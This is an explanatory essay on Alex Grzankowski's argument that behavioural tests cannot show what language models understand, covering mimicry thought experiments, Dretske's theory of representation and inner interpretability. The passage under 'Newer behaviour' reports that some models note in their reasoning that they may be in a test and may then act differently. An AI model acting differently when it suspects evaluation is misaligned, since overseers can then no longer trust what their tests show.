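# Alex Grzankowski's argument that behavioural tests cannot show what language models understand

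## What did Grzankowski argue, and against whom?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write essays, solve mathematical problems and hold long conversations. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any of this shows that the models understand what they write. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, the philosopher Alex Grzankowski (2024) argues that impressive output does not settle the question. He holds that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it carries out a task, so researchers should look at what goes on inside the model.

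Grzankowski works at Birkbeck, University of London. According to his Birkbeck profile page, *Alex Grzankowski*, his research centres on representation in the philosophy of mind and language, and the paper extends that interest to language models. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* received the paper in October 2023 and put it online on 11 January 2024.

### Language models from outside and from inside

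A language model is an artificial neural network: a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, its weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of its training consists of guessing the next one. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that might follow:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". To write a text, the model predicts a token, adds it to the sequence, and predicts the next token from the longer sequence.

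Training on an internet-sized collection of text produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on example prompts and responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights for each new input. In the transformer, the dominant design, every token starts out as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network revises that list based on other tokens. By a late layer, the list for the word "it" may carry information about which earlier noun "it" refers to. Looking inside a model means examining its weights and activations.

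Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. They consider it a fallacy because it confuses the system's training goal with a full description of what the system does. Grzankowski does not commit this fallacy, since he allows in a footnote that predicting the next word might turn out to be one way of understanding a language.

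Grzankowski uses the term "Black-box Interpretability" for judging a model's capacities from its inputs and outputs alone. This approach is appealing because the models have too many parameters for anyone to read through. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, mention a rumour that GPT-4, the model at the centre of this dispute, has 1.7 trillion. Inner interpretability is the study of a model's weights and activations to find out what it represents and which algorithms it runs.

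The word "inner" in this sense appears to come from *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works in which Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) used it for methods that explain a network's internal structures and representations. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) cited that survey in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, and wrote that the field had only recently acquired the name. Grzankowski does not cite the survey. Räuker and colleagues wanted tools that help engineers find and fix faults, and they left out black-box techniques while saying that these were no less valuable for making AI safe. Grzankowski is asking whether a model is intelligent, and he thinks studying its internals is a much better way to answer that than testing its behaviour.

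Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts "behavioral" with "mechanistic" interpretability and lists black-box/white-box and outer/inner as alternative labels. "Mechanistic interpretability" originally referred more narrowly to work on circuits, the parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour. Grzankowski treats mechanistic interpretability as a branch of inner interpretability. Chalmers also separates the search for a model's algorithms from the search for its representations, which are internal states that stand for something else, such as Paris or cats. Grzankowski wants to find both, but his case for intelligence depends on the representations.

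### The study he criticises

Grzankowski argues against *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 before its public release. They concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence, a system whose abilities aren't confined to one kind of task. They treated the ability to combine information from different fields and apply knowledge in new contexts as a key measure of intelligence, and they drew on psychologists' research on intelligence to design tasks that tested it.

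Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, describes several of the tests. The researchers asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers and to make every line of the proof rhyme, which it could also do in the style of Shakespeare. They asked the model, which worked only with text, to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams. They also used variations on the Sally–Anne test from developmental psychology, in which a child must say where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was out of the room. To answer correctly, the child must keep track of the character's false belief.

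Odd combinations of this kind are meant to control for memorisation. A model trained on much of the internet may have memorised the answers to familiar questions, but its training data is much less likely to include a rhyming proof about primes. Grzankowski accepts that novelty controls for memorisation at least in part. He also thinks the study is far better than the crudest way of questioning a machine. His example of the latter is Blake Lemoine, formerly of Google, who claimed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient because it had told him so.

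He reproduces two of the study's examples. Bubeck and colleagues present one as evidence that GPT-4 is creative and can synthesise information in a new way. They say the other, a conversation about undergraduate mathematics, "reflects profound understanding" of the concepts involved, which Grzankowski calls a "very bold claim". GPT-4 writes one expression wrongly in that conversation, but they take the later exchanges to show that the error "does not reflect a lack of understanding". Both conclusions are about what underlies GPT-4's output, but the researchers' only evidence was the output itself.

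Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their method was "somewhat subjective and informal" and might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. A critic held this admission against them in the Khaleej Times story *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. The story also reported that outside experts could not verify the claims, because Microsoft had tested an early version without the later fine-tuning against hate speech and misinformation. These complaints are fair, but Grzankowski's is different. If outsiders had repeated the tests under strict conditions and got the same answers, that would have weakened the critic's complaint but not Grzankowski's.

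GPT-4 is also an old model now. Millière and Buckner report that leading systems match or exceed people on benchmarks of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these systems also pass many behavioural tests, including the Turing test, which a machine passes if the person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human. Higher scores do not refute Grzankowski's argument, because it is about what any score can show.

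### Why the answer matters

Grzankowski names three things that depend on whether language models think, understand or are intelligent: how far people should trust the models' output, what benchmarks the models should be held to, and whether developers are on the way to creating something with moral worth of its own.

Grzankowski discusses trust a little more near the end of the paper. People often accuse language models of lying, but he argues that only a system with the right kind of cognitive activity can lie, assert or know anything. Unless we know whether a model is such a system, we cannot tell whether the accusation is literal or figurative.

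He adds an ethical case that does not depend on the machine's moral worth. Suppose that two models assess mortgage applications and neither has approved any Hispanic American applicants. One responds to a financially irrelevant property that, by chance, coincides perfectly with being a Hispanic American applicant. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses that representation in its decisions. A bank should shut both down, but Grzankowski thinks only the second is implementing racism, and he counts that as a moral difference in its own right, even though both models make the same decisions about this group.

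### The argument in outline

The paper does not number its steps. Laid out in order, they run as follows.

1. Bubeck and colleagues infer that GPT-4 is intelligent because it does well on the sorts of tasks that psychologists use to test humans and other animals.
2. With children, and with at least some animals, that inference is a good one, because evolutionary biology and the study of brains give independent reason to think that their inner workings resemble those of adult humans.
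3. No such background supports the inference for language models, which learn from massive amounts of internet text and run on silicon.
4. Moreover, a system can be a mimic: its behaviour looks intelligent, but an unintelligent process produces it.
5. So a language model's success on these tasks does not show that it is intelligent.
6. The intelligence at issue is cognitive intelligence, and cognition requires semantic sensitivity, which means that the system processes symbols at least partly because of what they mean.
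7. A system that learns can, at least in principle, acquire internal states that have meaning in their own right and that guide its activity because of that meaning.
8. Inner interpretability can help to find out whether a given model has such states.
9. So research into whether language models are intelligent should look inside them for representations that guide processing because of what they mean.

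The paper supports step 4 with thought experiments about mimics, step 7 with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of representation, and step 8 with two studies of small models.

Steps 1 to 5 form a complete argument against Bubeck and colleagues, and a reader can accept them while rejecting the later steps. For example, someone might agree that GPT-4's answers prove little but deny that meaning has to play a role in how an intelligent system operates. Grzankowski describes both the requirement in step 6 and Dretske's way of spelling it out as controversial.

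### How strong is the claim?

Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that behaviour alone is not enough to show that a model is intelligent. A stronger claim is that evidence from inside the model can help, and the strongest is that such evidence is required.

Grzankowski asserts that behaviour alone is not enough to show what a language model understands. He calls the black-box methodology "wrongheaded" and rejects the step from "it's good enough for humans" to "so it's good enough for LLMs". He makes an exception for people who think that intelligence simply *is* behaving enough like a known intelligent being. His argument will not persuade them, since on their view a successful mimic would be intelligent.

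Grzankowski also writes that looking at a system's inner workings leaves researchers "in a much better position to form hypotheses concerning intelligence". He thinks one study has already exposed what he calls a "dumb process" in this way, and another has found signs of something better.

Grzankowski never explicitly says that inner evidence is *required*. He says that cognition requires symbols to be processed because of their meaning, but this leaves open how an investigator might discover that a system meets that condition. Some passages suggest that behaviour could provide part of the evidence. He points out that investigators exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, by running more and better behavioural experiments. He also says that establishing an alien form of intelligence would take new tests, without adding that these would have to examine the system's inner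 workings. But elsewhere he suggests that a machine with a stored reply to every possible remark could pass both the Turing test and the kind of test that Bubeck and colleagues set. If that is right, it is hard to see which test of conversation could ever rule such a machine out. Overall, he seems to assert the two weaker claims and lean towards the strongest, that inner evidence is required, without committing himself to it.

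Grzankowski acknowledges that he gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence or cognition, and he calls his conclusion "modest". His main aim is to get the research on the right track. He thinks that language models do show real sparks of intelligence, hence his title, but that the reason to say so is "the activity under the hood" and not just what they say to people.

Later authors have mostly cited the paper for its framing. Chalmers cites it for the labels "outer" and "inner". Millière and Buckner cite it when they recommend interpretability methods as a way to go beyond behavioural evidence, though they also recommend well-designed behavioural experiments. Gottlieb and colleagues cite it when they present the study by Bubeck and colleagues as an example of the black-box strategy, which they sum up, "a bit crudely", as the thought that GPT-4 looks intelligent and therefore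 is. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves ask whether language models, if they think at all, do so by inference or only by association. To answer this, they ask what kinds of intervention can change a model's transitions from one thought to another. This test relies on observable behaviour, and they acknowledge that it somewhat resembles the black-box approach.

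## Why does he hold that behavioural tests cannot show that a model is intelligent?

Grzankowski has two worries about testing language models the way Bubeck and colleagues tested GPT-4. First, the tests come from research on children and animals, where psychologists can draw on background knowledge that nobody has about language models. Second, he thinks a mimic could pass them.

### Why the tests work on children and crows

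Suppose a child taking a false-belief test points to a place in a model kitchen where some cookies might be. Psychologists treat the right answer as a sign of intelligence. They don't seriously consider that the child might be a mimic, or a robot-like creature going through fixed motions. Grzankowski asks what entitles them to ignore these possibilities.

Grzankowski thinks researchers can draw conclusions from a child's answer on a test because they already know a lot about children. An adult who passes a similar test does so through some process in the brain that everyone accepts as cognitive. Evolutionary biology, brain imaging and surgery all give reason to think that children's brains work in much the same way. The best explanation of the child's answer is therefore that the same sort of process produced it. He says the same about a crow that bends a piece of straw and uses it to get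 food out of a bottle. Researchers can vary the task to check that the crow's behaviour is flexible, but a complicated, unintelligent process could still produce that behaviour. This is unlikely because of what biologists know about brains and evolution.

Nobody has this kind of knowledge about a language model, which learned from massive amounts of internet text and runs on silicon. Grzankowski objects that inferring intelligence from test scores relied on a similarity to humans that language models lack. He does not think that an intelligent machine has to resemble a human.

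He does not use probabilities, but Bayes' theorem shows how the worry works. If a system that passes a test is either intelligent or a mimic, then

P(intelligent | pass) / P(mimic | pass) = [P(intelligent) / P(mimic)] × [P(pass | intelligent) / P(pass | mimic)]

The first ratio on the right gives the odds that the system is intelligent before the test. These odds are very high for a child, but we don't know them for a language model. The last ratio measures how well the test separates intelligent systems from mimics. It is probably lower for a language model than for a child, because training on human writing would make even a mimic write like a human. If a mimic would pass half as often as an intelligent system, a pass only doubles the odds.

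One problem with this account is that parents knew their children were intelligent long before anyone had heard of evolution or scanned a brain. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book arguing that ChatGPT and similar systems have minds, point out that for a long time people knew a lot about one another's beliefs and desires but very little about the brain. Grzankowski could reply that parents have always known that children are the same kind of creature as themselves, and that language models lack even this similarity to us. Even then, a lack of background knowledge is a reason to demand more of a behavioural test, but it does not follow that no such test could be good enough.

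### Four mimics

Grzankowski's worry about mimicry starts from the intuition, which he thinks almost everyone shares, that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent. He adds that people do not consider impressive machines of the past, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to be intelligent, so we should expect today's models to be mimics too unless they are very different. This argument is weak, since GPT-4 does far more than play chess. He relies mainly on four examples.

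Clever Hans tapped his hoof fourteen times when someone asked him for 7 × 2, but he was responding to small, unintentional cues from people who had done the arithmetic themselves.

Grzankowski retells the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room as a carnival attraction. A visitor writes a Chinese sentence on a whiteboard and slides it into a box, and a sensible reply comes back in perfect Chinese. Inside, a very fast person who speaks only English looks up the shapes in tables and follows a flowchart to work out which marks to add. This person gets no answers from outside and has no idea what the conversation is about, so following a script can produce good answers without understanding. Grzankowski admits that the room is an imperfect mimic, because it would be slow and the intelligent person inside is a distraction.

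The philosopher Ned Block's Blockhead has neither flaw. Block assumes that a conversation has only finitely many sensible openings, each with finitely many sensible replies, and so on until the end. He imagines programmers storing all of these in a computer, which looks up its next line. Such a machine could talk about anything, but Block denies that it would be intelligent. Grzankowski sees no reason why someone couldn't adapt it to pass the tests that Bubeck and colleagues set.

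No real language model works like this. Suppose that the human speaks 20 times and chooses each time from 100 admissible sentences. The machine must store a path for every sequence of choices, which requires 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ paths. If GPT-4 has the rumoured 1.7 trillion parameters, that is about 6 × 10²⁷ paths per parameter. Millière and Buckner also deny that language models are literally Blockheads. Models memorise some training passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner add that a more careful sceptic will say that models fill in the gaps between memorised examples and cannot reliably go beyond them. This would explain why a model sometimes performs far worse after a superficial change to a task.

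A defender of GPT-4 can reply that the Chinese Room and Blockhead seem unintelligent because they can only follow a fixed script, and that GPT-4 doesn't have this limitation. Grzankowski agrees that language models have made important progress on flexibility and learning, but he thinks they might still be missing something. He illustrates this with a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

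Two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both islanders itself. The octopus has no script and learns as it goes, much as a language model does, but it does not seem to know what "coconut" means.

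Bender and Koller think the octopus probably doesn't comprehend that the signals have meaning. Grzankowski thinks this asks too much, because it comes close to saying that one must already be an intelligent language user to be one. He suggests instead that the octopus lacks semantic sensitivity, which means that what the signals mean does not explain how it processes them.

The arithmetic about stored conversations doesn't address this worry, because the octopus doesn't look its answers up. But the octopus is also the hardest example to be confident about. If it could keep up its side of any conversation for years, it might have had to work out a good deal about life on the islands, and then it is less obvious that it understands nothing. Grzankowski leaves room for this when he concedes that predicting the next word might be a way of understanding a language. The story shows that a system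 might respond flexibly without understanding, but it does not show that language models lack understanding.

### Would better experiments be enough?

Investigators worked out what the horse Clever Hans was doing without looking inside him. They questioned him with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with different people asking, and found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Researchers who test animals now often hide their faces for this reason. Grzankowski concedes that the case is quite favourable to Bubeck and colleagues' approach, since further behavioural tests, with better controls, revealed what Hans was doing.

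Millière and Buckner describe similar experiments on language models. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". A model that relied on the nearest noun would get this wrong, because "cabinet" is singular. In another experiment, researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still made the verb agree when many words came between them, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

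Millière and Buckner recommend looking inside models as well as testing their behaviour. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at grammatical agreement, which is strong evidence that it had been using the information. On this view, careful behavioural experiments rule out some shortcuts, and evidence from inside the model helps to decide between the remaining explanations. This seems right, and neither of Grzankowski's two worries counts against it.

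Gottlieb and colleagues rely more heavily on behaviour. They distinguish inference from association by what it takes to change a model's answers. Giving someone reasons does not remove an association. A person who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that the real cause was poison. Extinction and counterconditioning do work. Extinction means repeatedly presenting one thing without the other, and counterconditioning means attaching the opposite value, positive or negative, to the association.

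They then go through the ways of changing a language model:

- Further training on text works like extinction. A model that has only ever seen "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will stop following "sleep" with "furiously" after enough training on Wikipedia.
- Fine-tuning on human ratings works like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response.
- Adjusting the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random, does not act on any particular transition between thoughts.
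- Conversation is the hard case. If a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9.

Gottlieb and colleagues grant that the last example does not look much like associative learning, but they discount it because a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. They argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly stored in its weights, so it cannot come to believe what a user tells it, and something it doesn't believe cannot be its reason for anything. They conclude that if language models think, they probably think only by association.

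The argument depends on a fact about the inside of the model. Judged by behaviour alone, the conversation would look like evidence of inference. Someone who thinks a model can hold a temporary belief in its activations will reject this step, and studying the activations would be an obvious way to pursue the disagreement. The partly behavioural test therefore gives some support to Grzankowski's view that behaviour alone does not settle such questions.

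### The case for starting with behaviour

Cappelen and Dever reject this whole approach. Their bibliography does not list Grzankowski's paper, but they mention all four of his mimics. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that people can tell things with minds from things without them, and would put the success rate at well over 99%.

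They say thought experiments about mimics show only that this evidence could be misleading. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, the mere possibility that he is innocent does not make it less reasonable to suspect him. A sceptic has to identify some feature that the mimics lack, show that a mind requires it, and show that language models lack it too.

Grzankowski argues that language models' behaviour doesn't settle whether they have minds. He doesn't claim to have shown that they lack semantic sensitivity, and his argument doesn't require it. He does need a reason to take the possibility of mimicry seriously, and the models' training provides one. A system trained to continue human writing might well give human-sounding answers whether or not it understood them, and people built up their record of detecting minds when hardly any such systems existed. Cappelen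 and Dever also appeal to the billions of interactions in which users have judged that ChatGPT understands them. But if its fluency is misleading, it misleads all of those users in the same way, so the number of interactions adds little evidence.

Cappelen and Dever have a better argument about Clever Hans. They imagine a mathematician who makes a few chalk marks, watches the audience's faces, and continues with whatever excites them. Unlike Hans, this "Clever Mathematician" can prove lemmas and use them to prove theorems. At some point, they say, he is simply a mathematician with an unusual method. Discovering an unimpressive process behind a performance does not always discredit it. It discredited Hans because his trick worked for so few tasks. Grzankowski accepts that an unfamiliar process might be intelligent, but he offers no general way of telling which ones are.

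Cappelen and Dever also deny that mechanistic interpretability could settle what a model thinks. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a "Chomsky module" that holds the rules of grammar. She hardly ever uses it to produce sentences. Instead, she takes old sentences from memory and swaps some of the words, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects her shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think that she is still following the rules of grammar, although someone who examined her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. They then imagine that the module is no longer in her head and that the corrections come from a linguist or from the habits of her community. In the same way, a language model might carry out a step of logical reasoning that researchers cannot find inside it.

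They also think that finding something inside a network is not enough. Researchers sometimes work out which image most strongly activates part of a network, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that this part detects snouts. But the image is just a pattern of pixels that the researchers interpret as a snout. Something about the system itself has to give it that meaning.

Grzankowski could accept the point about snouts, because he takes his account of meaning from philosophy and looks to interpretability for evidence that a model satisfies it. Cappelen and Dever allow that the two together might support conclusions about thought. The Chomsky module is a harder case for anyone who says inner evidence is required. If the module is in the speaker's head, a longer study that covered learning as well as speaking could find it. If it is in the community, the example depends on a controversial view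 of what following a rule involves. If that view is correct, researchers could search a model thoroughly, find no reasoning, and wrongly conclude that the model does not reason.

### Has Grzankowski changed his mind?

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) come closer to Cappelen and Dever than the earlier paper would suggest. They argue that if an interlocutor seems coherent, rational and motivated over a long conversation, we should treat it as having a mind until we find a reason not to. Without special grounds for distrusting appearances, they write, "only chauvinism should lead us to an initial denial of mindedness". They regard people's widespread habit of ascribing mental states to language models as a basis for doing so, though one that further evidence could overturn.

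Grzankowski and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from a model's failures. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. In their view, this is like a limitation of perception, which reveals little about the ability to reason.

The 2025 paper revises Grzankowski's earlier starting point. In 2024 he said that a model's silicon hardware and its training on the internet "should give us serious pause" before we draw conclusions from its behaviour. The 2025 paper treats a human-like body as irrelevant in principle and argues that facts about training seldom rule out a mental explanation. Someone who followed the earlier paper would suspend judgement about a fluent chatbot, while a follower of the later one would provisionally credit it with some beliefs.

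The rest of the later view is consistent with the earlier one. Grzankowski and colleagues are most willing to ascribe states that require relatively little, such as beliefs and desires. They suggest that imaginative creativity and rational deliberation may require considerably more, so Bubeck and colleagues' claim that GPT-4 is creative would still need further support. On the account of belief they use as an example, a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. Behaviour can be a good reason to ascribe such a state, but whether the model has it depends on what is going on inside the model.

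### Newer behaviour

Models have since done things that are very hard to explain by memorisation. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models cannot have memorised the solutions. A careful sceptic can still say that Olympiad problems resemble earlier ones, and that the models interpolated between examples they had seen.

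The worry about the octopus also remains. A computer can check each step of a formal proof by its form alone, without understanding what the proof is about, and a sceptic can say that the models likewise found their solutions without understanding them. This explanation becomes harder to believe as the problems get harder, but solving them does not rule it out.

Behaviour in tests has become harder to interpret because some models now write, in their reasoning before an answer, that they may be in a test. A model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Hans's investigators could remove cues by covering his eyes and bringing in questioners who did not know the answers, but with a language model the wording of the test may itself be the cue. This is mainly a problem for tests of how a model tends to act, because a correct proof is correct whether or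 not the model detects a test.

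## What does he say one should look for inside a model?

Grzankowski wants researchers to look for representations that guide a model's processing because of what they mean. A model must contain such representations if it has semantic sensitivity. To defend this proposal, he has to explain why cognition requires semantic sensitivity and how the meaning of a state could affect what a machine does.

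### Why meaning has to make a difference

Grzankowski explains what is wrong with mimics by contrasting a reflex with a deliberate action. When a doctor taps your knee, your leg kicks, but not because of anything you think. You could also make that movement on purpose, because you think kicking the doctor would be good revenge for a painful injection. The octopus's replies are more like the reflex.

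He distinguishes cognitive intelligence, which Bubeck and colleagues were testing, from athletic and emotional intelligence. He finds it "exceedingly plausible" that cognition requires the right kind of symbol manipulation, but does not derive this from anything more basic. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) defends nearly the same requirement, which she calls the "Functioning Criterion". Her reason is that if the meanings of a system's states have little to do with why it behaves as it does, it is hard to say that its behaviour reflects an understanding of those meanings.

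It is not obvious how meaning could affect what a machine does. Dretske imagined a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word that means love. The same sound would have shattered the glass if it had meant something else, and a lower note with the same meaning would have left it intact. A computer seems rather like the glass, because its circuits respond to the physical form of a symbol whatever the symbol means.

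### Dretske's account

Grzankowski takes his answer from Dretske. Let S be an internal state of a system, F a feature of its environment, and A something that the system does. S comes to represent F in the following way:

1. S indicates F, which means that the two are reliably correlated.
2. The system recruits S to cause A, because S indicates F.
3. S thereby represents F.

Suppose a creature tends to be in a certain brain state when nutritious fruit is hanging overhead. When this state makes the creature raise its arm, the creature usually gets food, and over time this reward strengthens the link between the state and the movement. The link would not have been strengthened if the state had not indicated fruit. So the state now represents fruit, and this helps explain why it makes the creature raise its arm.

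Correlation alone is not enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that smoke is correlated with fire but represents fire for a system only if the system uses it to find out about fire. They add that a history of learning or selection makes error possible. Evolution selected certain cells in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

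Dretske's thermostat example shows what "because" means in the second step. A strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, which closes a circuit and turns on the boiler. Dretske calls the drop in temperature the triggering cause. Bending the strip turns on the boiler because an engineer wired it that way, and the engineer did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. This is a structuring cause, which explains why one event leads to another. The meaning of the strip's shape explains why the system was set up as it is, but does not exert an additional force on the strip.

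Grzankowski says that an ordinary computer processing an eight-bit instruction doesn't think, just as a thermostat doesn't. The first four bits select an operation and the other four select a location in memory, so we can read the instruction as "load address 3 into registry 6". But the bits could have stood for something else, and they mean what they do because of how someone designed the machine.

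Learning, together with evolution in the fruit-gatherer's ancestors, recruited the state that indicates fruit, so no designer was needed. Grzankowski calls the result original intentionality, which is the meaning a system's states have in their own right, and he sees in it "the very beginnings of mindedness". He thinks a neural network could in principle acquire it too, because training adjusts its weights in response to its successes and failures. Engineers choose the training data and the goal, but they do not usually decide which internal state stands for what.

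### The level of representations

Suppose you see Sam waving a book around an office. A neuroscientist explains that Sam's brain is in state B, with a rush of neurochemical activity. A philosopher explains that Sam wants to swat a fly and believes a book will work. Both explanations can be true, but only the philosopher's makes sense of what Sam is doing. Grzankowski thinks the same holds for language models. He says a description of a model's lowest-level mechanisms has "no hope" of revealing whether the model is intelligent, because it leaves out representations.

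This claim is too strong if it means that the low-level facts don't determine which of a network's states are representations. Chalmers recalls the philosopher David Lewis's problem of how to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. If Dretske is right, someone who knew everything about a network and its training could likewise work out which of its states are representations. Grzankowski's point holds as advice about what to look for, since a list of every multiplication in the network would not show which patterns matter.

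His two mortgage models, one responding to an irrelevant property and the other to a representation of ethnicity, illustrate the same idea. Both do arithmetic, and we can see the moral difference only by asking what their states represent. But the irrelevant property coincides perfectly with being a Hispanic American applicant, so a state that indicates one also indicates the other. If the coincidence held throughout training, it is unclear which property the state was recruited to indicate. Researchers could invent applicants who have only one of the two properties and see whom each model rejects. That would be a behavioural test, and it could reveal a good deal about which property affects each model's decisions.

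Philosophers have long faced this problem with toads, whose brain states might represent flies, shadows or nutritious things. Grzankowski replies that increasingly careful experiments have narrowed down what those states represent, and he expects interpretability research to do the same for models.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski and two philosophers of biology, Downes and Forber, defend higher-level explanations on different grounds. They observe that if we insist on the lowest level, a model only crunches numbers and does not even predict words. We call it a next-token predictor because developers optimised it for predicting tokens, but they later optimise it for answering questions and giving advice as well. They think language models are more like Play-Doh than WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to develop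 it as one, adding colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on their view it is still only a water displacer, because there is little evidence that its makers changed the formula for that purpose.

They also argue that the description "next-token predictor" leaves too much unexplained, such as why one model is good at answering questions about baseball and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, while another is the reverse. They explicitly set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning. A system can have the function of answering questions and still be a mimic, so the paper supports looking above the level of tokens but does not show that there are representations to find there.

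Chalmers thinks finding representations of single concepts is not enough either. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even with a complete proposition, the model could be treating it as true, aiming to bring it about, or merely supposing it. Believing that banks often deny loans to a certain group is very different from having this as a goal. Chalmers therefore proposes "propositional interpretability", which looks for a system's attitudes to propositions. His long-term challenge is to build a "thought log" that records the most relevant attitudes over time.

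This would improve on Grzankowski's treatment of the mortgage models. A model might represent an applicant's ethnicity to correct for bias in the credit records, and it would be wrong to call the model racist just for using that representation. But having the attitudes Chalmers describes does not show that a system is intelligent. He counts even a thermostat as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and aiming at 70, in a generalised sense that does not require a mind.

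### Does training recruit states for what they indicate?

Grzankowski and his co-authors give one reason to think that training resembles natural selection. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each possible response has a score, and the system chooses responses at random in proportion to their scores:

P(response i) = scoreᵢ / (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ)

A successful response gains a higher score, so the system chooses it more often. If we treat each score as the number of individuals in a population that make that response, the same description fits a successful type spreading by natural selection.

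Mutations are random, whereas the procedure that trains a large network calculates which changes to the weights will reduce the error. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this difference does not matter, because both processes provide a standard by which a state can succeed or fail. This seems right, since animals do not learn by random mutation either.

A more serious doubt is about what training recruits a state *for*. Titus suggests that language models succeed only because the positions of words correlate with their meanings. People choose words for what they mean, so a model that tracks only where words tend to occur will still produce text that looks meaningful. She calls this the Statistical Hypothesis. In Dretske's terms, a state might indicate rain, but training might have recruited it only because it also indicates that the word "umbrella" is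 likely to come next.

Grzankowski says that he largely agrees with Titus, whose paper came out before his, but that she seems more sceptical about whether the right kind of representations will emerge. She doubts that fine-tuning made ChatGPT sensitive to meaning. She thinks it is promising to intervene on a network's states and test whether they play the roles that an explanation in terms of meaning would give them, but she does not think a study of this kind on BERT, an older language model, provided strong evidence.

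The Statistical Hypothesis does not follow from the fact that a model learns to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. For example, a system that keeps track of where towns are will be better at continuing a story about a road trip. Training would then recruit a state because it indicates a location, which helps the model predict the text. Whether this has happened in a particular model is an empirical question, and examining the finished model can answer only part of it. An intervention can show that a state now causes a certain output, but Dretske also requires that the state got this role because of what it indicated, which is a fact about the model's training.

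### How could a model trained on text represent anything else?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of symbols leads to other strings, never to the things they stand for. Neural networks compute with lists of numbers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding difficulty for them the vector grounding problem.

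A model's states need to connect to the things themselves, and giving it pictures does not automatically make that connection. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. This network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it would still be linking recordings to other recordings.

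Grzankowski raises this problem in a footnote, asking how a system could indicate something that it never receives as input. He sketches three possible answers and leaves the question for future work:

- **Borrowed meaning.** A model's states might get their meaning from the sentences it reads, which are already meaningful. But it is not obvious that the model makes any use of what those sentences mean.
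- **Human feedback.** Reinforcement by human supervisors might connect the model to the world. Short of giving it sensors, he considers this the best bet, although the model does not intend to refer to things as its supervisors do.
- **Internal meaning.** Perhaps meaning depends on relations within the system, in which case learning from text without any supervision might be enough.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject a version of the internal answer. Many different networks of representations could each be consistent, so something outside the network must determine which one is about our world, and they favour human feedback for this role. A model already has an indirect causal connection to the world through the people who wrote its training text, much as we are connected to Aristotle only through what others have written. If raters then reward true statements, the model's success depends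 on how the world is, and not only on which words are likely.

However, raters will reward a falsehood if they believe it, so training might recruit states that indicate what raters will approve of rather than what is true. Feedback connects a model to the world more securely when it depends partly on what actually happens, for example when developers run a program the model has written and reward the model only if the program works.

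### Meaningful words without a mind

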